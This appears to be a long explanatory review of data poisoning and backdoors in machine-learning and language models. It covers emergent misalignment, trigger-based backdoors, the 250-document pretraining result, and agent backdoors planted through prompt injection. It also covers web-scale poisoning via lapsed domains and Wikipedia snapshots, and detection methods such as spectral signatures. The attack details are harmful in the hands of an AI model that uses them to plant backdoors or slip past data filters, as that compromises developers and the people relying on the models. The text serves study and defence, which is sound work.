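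Koh and Liang later showed that influence functions lead to a mathematically equivalent attack, and applied it to a neural network that told dogs from fish. For each of 591 test images, they made changes too small to see in one of the 1,800 training images. This reversed the model's answer on 57% of the test images. Altering ten training images for each test image reversed all but one. They retrained only the network's last layer, though, and they expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

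### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The attacks described so far change the model's answers to normal inputs, so the hospital has some chance of noticing them. Suppose someone relabels 100 notes about chest pain as "not urgent". The model also trains on correctly labelled notes about chest pain, so it learns a compromise between the two and gets worse at recognising heart attacks. A test with enough chest pain cases would show the decline.

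Now suppose that the same 100 notes also contain an odd phrase that staff never use, such as "arrived by blue tram". The model can fit these notes without compromising on chest pain, by learning an extra rule about the phrase. A very simple model shows why. Let the urgency score of a note x be

$$s(x)=g(x)+b\,t(x)$$

where g(x) is the part of the score that comes from the medical content, t(x) is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is a parameter that training sets. The model flags the note as urgent if s(x) is above zero. In an honest note t(x) is 0, so b has no effect on the score, and honest notes exert no pull on b at all. Only the poisoned notes do, and they all push it down. If a heart attack normally scores +4 and training has set b to −10, the same heart attack with the phrase scores −6, and the system doesn't flag it.

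The hospital then tests the model on 1,000 notes that it kept out of training. If none of them contains the phrase, b doesn't affect any answer, and the test accuracy is the same as it would be without the backdoor rule. Even if the phrase appeared by chance in one note in 100,000, the test would have only about a 1% chance of including it, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake. A larger test of the same kind would barely help. The hospital would have to guess the phrase or look for the backdoor in some other way.

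Real networks do not store the trigger in a separate parameter, so a backdoor can slightly change how the network handles other inputs. But a large network has room for a rule that rarely applies, and training creates no pressure to remove a rule that lowers the loss on some examples without raising it on others. Additional clean notes don't contradict the rule unless they contain the trigger phrase, which helps explain why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

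### Narrow training with broad effects

A backdoor confines the damage to a rare input, but training data on one narrow subject sometimes changes a model's behaviour on many others.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning malicious or harmful in this way, but only 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48 were.

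Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was explicitly requested for teaching purposes. This suggests that the change depended on what the answers implied about whoever was giving them, not on the flaws alone.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. They list deliberate poisoning, for instance through a developer's fine-tuning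 service, as one way this could happen in practice.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight public models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. The average rise in these behaviours, as a fraction of the largest rise possible, was 0.565 for the worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, which had also lost some of its general ability, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of that model's unusual design untouched. The original eight questions missed some changes. Across the eight models, training on the insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it did increase discrimination.

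The hospital's triage system outputs one of two labels, so a broad change in the model's character would have few ways to appear in its output. Such a change would matter much more in a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

### Why the effect spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. A malicious adviser would write insecure code, so making the model more like one lowers the training loss, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found a pattern that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned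 models suppressed such answers.

Nadaf identified a set of such patterns in one public model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result does not show that these patterns cause only the broader misalignment. In Nadaf's runs on code, the teaching examples caused at least as much misalignment as the insecure ones, contrary to the original result.

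The characters presumably come from the web text used in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the patterns to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did.

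*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a different explanation, in which being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad at one task and reaches a lower loss. On this view, training drifts towards the broad solution because it is easier to find, whether or not anything like a character is involved.

Before fine-tuning a model, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far its activations on hundreds of test prompts were from its activations on the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. For three of their four datasets, though, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to misbehave, so distance may not be the whole cause. They reject the idea that the fine-tuned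 model switches to an evil persona, since the pattern did not appear when they told a model to play an evil character. They also found that training examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment, on average, as examples with the same content written as advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict where the misalignment will appear.

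*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the apparent quick recovery of misaligned models depended on the length of the answers in the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this effect largely disappeared once the answer lengths matched.

These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The experiments that strengthen or suppress internal patterns are good evidence that something like a character trait affects the model's answers. The results on distance and format are good evidence against a complete change of character, since a model that had become evil throughout should also misbehave on prompts unlike its training data. Fine-tuning may strengthen a trait mainly in situations that resemble the training data. But the studies used different models and datasets, and Domingues and colleagues still describe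 the cause as contested.

### Misbehaviour that good data hides

If resemblance to the training data matters, a model might pass a general test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles that data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, which suggests that fish had become a trigger even outside cooking, the only subject of the training recipes.

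Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced stronger results. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the questions asked for answers in a format that resembled the training code. In a real training set, harmful examples would nearly always be mixed with a lot of harmless data, so developers should probably expect misalignment to be hidden in this way.

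The finding also casts doubt on further training as a cure for misalignment. Wang and colleagues had trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, after which almost none of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and could still bring the misbehaviour back with prompts that resembled code. They also found that GPT-4.1, when trained on the teaching examples that had seemed harmless in the original study, misbehaved if the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

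### Traits passed through numbers

In all these experiments, a careful reader could in principle have found something wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student, which has never seen the instruction about cats, becomes more likely to say "cat".

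The proposed explanations all depend on a model using the same parameters for many purposes. Zur and colleagues suggest that some tokens are entangled, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues trace the effect to the few places in the lists where the teacher and the student would have produced different digits. When they left those tokens out of the loss, the effect disappeared.

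Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a training shortcut that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank, or size, of this addition limits how complicated the change can be. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at lower and higher ones, and absent when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that a limited addition cannot copy the teacher's digits separately, so it copies some of the preference that shaped them.

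The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student model to prefer wolves, using number lists that followed a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned a wolf in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. The prompt acted like a backdoor's trigger, so a test with the wrong prompt would have missed the preference.

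This makes numbers an unreliable way to poison a model, since the attacker would need the developer to use a suitable rank and the same prompt, but the method could still work. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains the effect there.

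## How much poisoned data is needed, and who could place it

Until 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more data, so an attacker would have to write more poisoned text.

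Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The number needed stayed about the same as the models and their training sets grew.

### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times with different random settings.

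Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a string of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

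The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, although the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ for another behaviour or training method.

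A second set of experiments used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from one of these copies, adding poisoned samples meant to teach it a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on largely determined whether the attack worked. Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

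### Why more clean data did not help

The 250 poisoned documents push the model towards the backdoor about as far in a large training set as in a small one, even though a larger n reduces each example's weight in the average loss, which is one part in n. This is because a training program also takes more steps through a larger dataset. If every batch contains 1,000 examples and the program goes through the data once, a poisoned document makes up a thousandth of one step, whether the dataset has a million examples or a billion. Clean documents without the trigger do little to undo that step.

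If this explanation is right, larger steps should reduce the number of poisoned samples needed, and they did. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, it took 90 poisoned samples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time at the smallest step size, but only 20 at a step size 16 times as large.

General degradation follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned share ε of the pretraining data worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

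$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. A simple argument predicts that a is 2. A small share of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data has already brought the clean loss to its lowest point, where the curve is flat, so a small move of size ε raises the loss only by about ε². Halving the share of poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

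In the experiments, however, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data. A learner can let in less poison by ignoring extreme examples, but it then loses this information. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the exponent also depended on the amount of data per parameter. For one plausible distribution of rare examples, cutting the share of poison tenfold reduced the damage by a factor of 4 when data was limited and by a factor of 21 when it was plentiful.

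Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to corrupt a noticeable share of its training data, but planting a simple backdoor takes a certain number of poisoned documents rather than a share of the data.

For a preference that needs no trigger, it is less clear whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data matters more. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. A model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, 0.01% of its data, and favoured the chosen company 9.5 percentage points more often than a clean model did. A model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, only 0.001% of its data, and its preference rose by 11.1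 points. This suggests that the amount matters more, although the two models also differed in size.

### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so a given number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In their tests, the number of poisoned samples still mattered more than their share, as increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many the attack needed.

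They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth.

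For the hospital, 50 to 90 poisoned samples would be less than 1% of its 10,000 training notes. A triage model has a different task, so the number needed could be higher or lower. But collecting ten times as many notes probably wouldn't protect the hospital from a backdoor.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors to varying degrees. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly as clean pretraining continued. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they had too few cases to say why. In Llama, when all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

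### From 250 documents to today's leading models

The pretraining result raises the concern that today's leading models are exposed, because 250 documents were enough at every size tested and anyone may be able to put 250 documents on the web. Each step of this argument needs checking.

The backdoors in the pretraining experiments required only a crude change in the model's output, to gibberish or German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

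Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a more dangerous effect, which was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that act by running commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command.

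With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the 2,500 documents contained slightly more poisoned text than the 250 that had reliably caused gibberish output, so the more complex behaviour apparently needs much more poisoned data or a better design.

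The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. When they imitated conversations with an agent instead of describing the rule in ordinary prose, the 92.7% dropped to 3.2%. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no attack using the same number of documents could work.

The effect of scale is also uncertain. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has published a test at that scale, but the trend so far gives no reason to expect size to protect a model. Hu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones were more vulnerable. With the file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

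The evidence is mixed on whether further training after pretraining removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models on examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. In the 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived later training, but a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The agent backdoor survived all three later stages of training, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first and 92.7% after the last.

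*Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the training data of models that reason in writing, also found that clean fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. In the study by Graf and colleagues, however, the company preferences faded, especially in the larger models, which kept less than 15% of the effect.

These results may be compatible. Later training can suppress a behaviour it directly corrects, such as answering in German, and it changes how a model answers everyday questions about cars. It is less likely to affect a response to a trigger that never appears in the later data. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour to correct can't rely on later training to remove it.

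The last step of the argument is that documents on the web end up in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this happens to comments that outsiders post on other people's websites. They simulated the posting on stored copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The planted text survived text extraction on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived also passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

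At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of these pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,000. But real websites block spam, which the simulation did not capture. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the 250 documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect.

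The filters let through 5.5% of poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so they discarded most pages whether or not they were poisoned. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the tests, this removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A common way of preparing data can therefore stop the gibberish attack, the one for which there is the best evidence that 250 documents are enough.

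The argument removes one reason for thinking today's leading models are safe, which was that their training sets are too large for a small attacker to matter. It does not show that these models are vulnerable to a 250-document attack.

### False medical articles in a training set

An attacker may not need a trigger. A person who wants a chatbot to give bad medical advice could publish the advice and wait for a developer to collect it. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), using The Pile, a widely used public training set that includes medical papers.

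The researchers used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. Their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have told them apart by their scores.

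A 4.8% increase is a much weaker effect than a backdoor that works nearly every time. But it requires no trigger, so any patient who asks about vaccines could receive the bad advice. The training set also contained many true articles about vaccines, which did not cancel out the effect.

Alber and colleagues also proposed screening a model's output for false statements by comparing it with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flagged content that is harmful, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one flagged passage in five was a false alarm. The screen requires no information about how the model was trained, so it is useful to a hospital that downloaded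 its model. But it is of little use for claims the graph doesn't cover, such as those about new treatments.

Table: amount of poison and measured effect in four pretraining experiments

| Experiment | Poisoned text | Share of training data | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Gibberish after a trigger | Reliable success |
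| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | A malicious command after a rare trigger | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | About 520,000 tokens | 0.001% | Preference for a company | Up 11.2 points, but only 2.3 after fine-tuning |
| Alber and colleagues | 2,000 articles, 1 million tokens | 0.001% | False claims about vaccines | 4.8% more harmful content |

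### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Posting comments on web pages is an unreliable way to get poisoned data into a training set, because the attacker usually can't know which pages the developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which the attacker can know this.

The first involves datasets that, like CommonPool, list the addresses of images instead of containing them. The curator checks a picture when compiling the list, but a developer who uses the list months later downloads whatever is at the address then. Suppose the company that photographed the runner goes out of business and stops paying for its domain. A stranger can buy the domain and put a different picture at the same address. The dataset still lists that address with the runner's name as the caption, so a new download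 pairs the name with the stranger's picture.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022 and 2023. They estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in the large datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 at the time. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their addresses had lapsed. The researchers bought some of the lapsed addresses, served no images from them, and recorded who tried to download any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

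To test whether such a small share could do damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter label a chosen harmless image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

The other case involves Wikipedia, which made official copies of its articles twice a month in a predictable order. Developers usually train on these copies. Editors often remove a false edit within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the page first, the false version stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English articles this way. They add that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep the real figure lower. Several smaller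 language editions were more vulnerable.

The researchers warned the curators before publishing, and six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to discard any image whose hash doesn't match.

Hashes are effective against replaced images, but using them also means losing a lot of data, because websites often resize or compress their pictures, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. This may be why some curators don't use hashes. Three large datasets released after the warning did not include hashes.

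For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the pages in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for waiting five minutes.

### Contractors, shared datasets and agents' records

Strangers can add to pretraining data because it comes from the public web. Fine-tuning data usually comes from fewer people, but each of them has more influence. Developers often hire contractors to write or rate examples, and an attacker could become one. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility, but say that researchers have studied how feasible it is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning the web. Their results make it more worrying, because the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 examples, which one person could write in a few days.

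A developer can also import poisoned data by using a public dataset. Anyone who follows the *Rufus-Air* recipe, for example, depends on how careful the curators of all 17 of its datasets were. Using a public model creates a similar dependence. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

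Developers can also train agents on a newer kind of data, step-by-step records of a stronger agent using websites. They fine-tune a cheaper model on these records so that it learns to do the same work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways an attacker could corrupt this process: supplying poisoned records, publishing a base model that already contains a backdoor, or planting instructions on a website that the stronger agent visits.

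The last method needs no access to the training set. The stronger agent reads the hidden instruction (a prompt injection), obeys it and produces a record of itself doing something harmful. When the developer trains another agent on that record, that agent learns a lasting tendency to do the same. In one test, 200 of 4,000 records contained such harmful behavior.

Boisvert and colleagues report that all three methods worked, and that a small number of poisoned demonstrations could make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in simulated shops and websites. A company could block this leak by limiting which outside addresses its agents can contact, but that would not prevent every harmful action a backdoor might cause.

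### Experiments and real incidents

The researchers ran all these attacks under controlled conditions, poisoning their own copies of datasets, training their own models or simulating the websites. The results show what is technically possible, but not how often anyone tries it.

The confirmed cases described earlier, such as the chatbot Tay and the attacks on spam filters, involved systems that kept learning from their users. There is much less evidence of poisoning in large web datasets. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought lapsed web addresses to poison a dataset, and found none in the two collections they examined. One address looked suspicious, but its new owner was only using it to show advertisements.

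News reports can make data poisoning seem better documented than it is, because security companies also use "poisoned" and "backdoor" to describe attacks on ordinary software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two releases of a programming package that someone had altered to steal passwords and access keys. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake add-on for programmers that gave an intruder continuing access to their computers. Both incidents affected tools that people use to build or run AI systems, but the malicious code was in the software rather than in anything a model had learned.

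The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks on training data are rare. Developers seldom publish their data, and a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, so a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Some people are certainly trying to poison models, since members of r/poisonai post their inventions in public, but it is much harder to find out whether any of those posts has changed a model.

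## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

An investigator who suspects poisoning can ask whether a particular record or a particular model is poisoned, and the answers may differ. When Souly and colleagues planted 100 poisoned documents in a training set, the backdoor failed, so a good data filter would have found poison even though the model worked normally. The hospital could instead have clean notes but a backdoor in the public model it downloaded.

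What someone can check for poisoning depends mostly on what they can access. A developer has the training data and can discard suspicious records before training starts. A hospital that downloads a model has its parameters but not its training data, and customers of a commercial chatbot can see only its answers. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, methods for examining a finished model typically need its parameters and a small set of data known to be clean.

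### Tests for unusual records

The simplest data filters discard whatever is unlike the rest. A filter for blood pressure readings could discard any value far from the median. Text filters often measure perplexity under a separate language model, which is high when the words are hard to predict. Souly and colleagues trained models to write gibberish using documents that contained strings of random tokens, and a perplexity filter would probably catch those documents.

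A perplexity filter works only if poisoned examples are less predictable than clean ones, which is not true if the attacker writes fluently. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters on poisoned training examples presented as practice material for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The perplexity filter was set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples written for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and none of those whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks.

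The other filter ranked examples by their loss after some training on the poisoned data, and treated a high loss as suspicious. This also failed, because the model had learned the poisoned answers unusually well. In two of the three tasks, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. A filter that removed the examples with the *lowest* loss would have worked almost perfectly there, but the defender would have had to know that beforehand. Plenty of clean examples also have a low loss because they are easy.

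### Spectral signatures

Poisoned samples that a reader would pass over can still stand out inside a model that has trained on them. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, the input's *representation* at that layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training exaggerates whatever the poisoned samples have in common, because the trigger is such a good predictor of the label. Their method looks for the resulting pattern in five steps:

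1. Train a model on the suspect data, and collect the representations of all the examples that share a label.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each one.
3. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

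In symbols, the score of example i is

$$\tau_i=\bigl((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

where r_i is its representation, r̄ is the average representation and v is the direction of greatest variation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 notes labelled "not urgent", of which 50, or 1%, are poisoned. The representations of the clean notes have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned notes lie 20 units away from them in one direction. A group that makes up a share ε of the data and lies a distance d from the rest adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. The poisoned notes add 0.0099 × 400, or about 4, so the variance rises from 1 to about 5, and the method picks out this direction. The average moves only 0.2 units towards the poisoned notes, so a clean note scores about 1 on average, and a poisoned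 one close to 400.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark and the wrong label. In the worst case they report for their main network, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A model trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. In many other runs, the filter removed every poisoned image.

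The filter also discarded many clean images. It removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender thinks likely, and it does so for every label because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With an assumed limit of 250, it removes 375 images for each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is about 7% of the dataset. The retrained models still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly.

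The spectral signatures method relies on poisoned samples having a strong feature in common and making up a reasonable fraction of the examples being compared. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates poisoned from clean samples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, the distance has to be about 24 standard deviations. For 250 documents among 100 million, it has to be about 1,550. The method may also work at smaller distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But in the hospital example, a fraction that small would add only 0.001 to the variance, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between documents. Pretraining text also lacks labels that would divide it into smaller groups, so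 a defender would need another way to split it.

### Clusters and automated reviewers

*Clustering* also uses representations, but sorts similar examples into groups instead of measuring them along one direction. Most of the hospital's "not urgent" notes would describe sprains, coughs and other minor complaints. If a small, compact group with the same label described crushing chest pain, somebody should read those notes. Clustering depends on poisoned samples resembling each other more than they resemble clean samples with the same label. It also finds harmless groups, such as the notes of the doctor who saw only minor cases and always signed with the same abbreviation.

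A more recent filter for captioned images, *TraceGuard* (2026), combines several rankings of suspicious examples and looks for patterns that those examples share. Unlike the spectral method, it doesn't need an estimate of how much poison there is. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removed good examples from datasets with no poison. An attacker who knows the method might also be able to evade it.

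A language model can also review the records one at a time and recognise a dangerous claim in fluent prose, which a perplexity filter would let through. But this works only if the individual record contains a fault and the reviewer has been told what kind of fault to look for. If an attacker chose true notes about harmless chest pain to mislead the hospital's model, each note would pass the review.

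*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language model reviewer and three anomaly detectors on poisoned examples that attackers could submit to a fine-tuning project open to public contributions. These examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with no harmful content. The reviewer judged each example on criteria such as safety, privacy and relevance to the task. Most of the settings tested detected no poisoned examples. The most promising one, an anomaly detector applied to the answers, still missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378.

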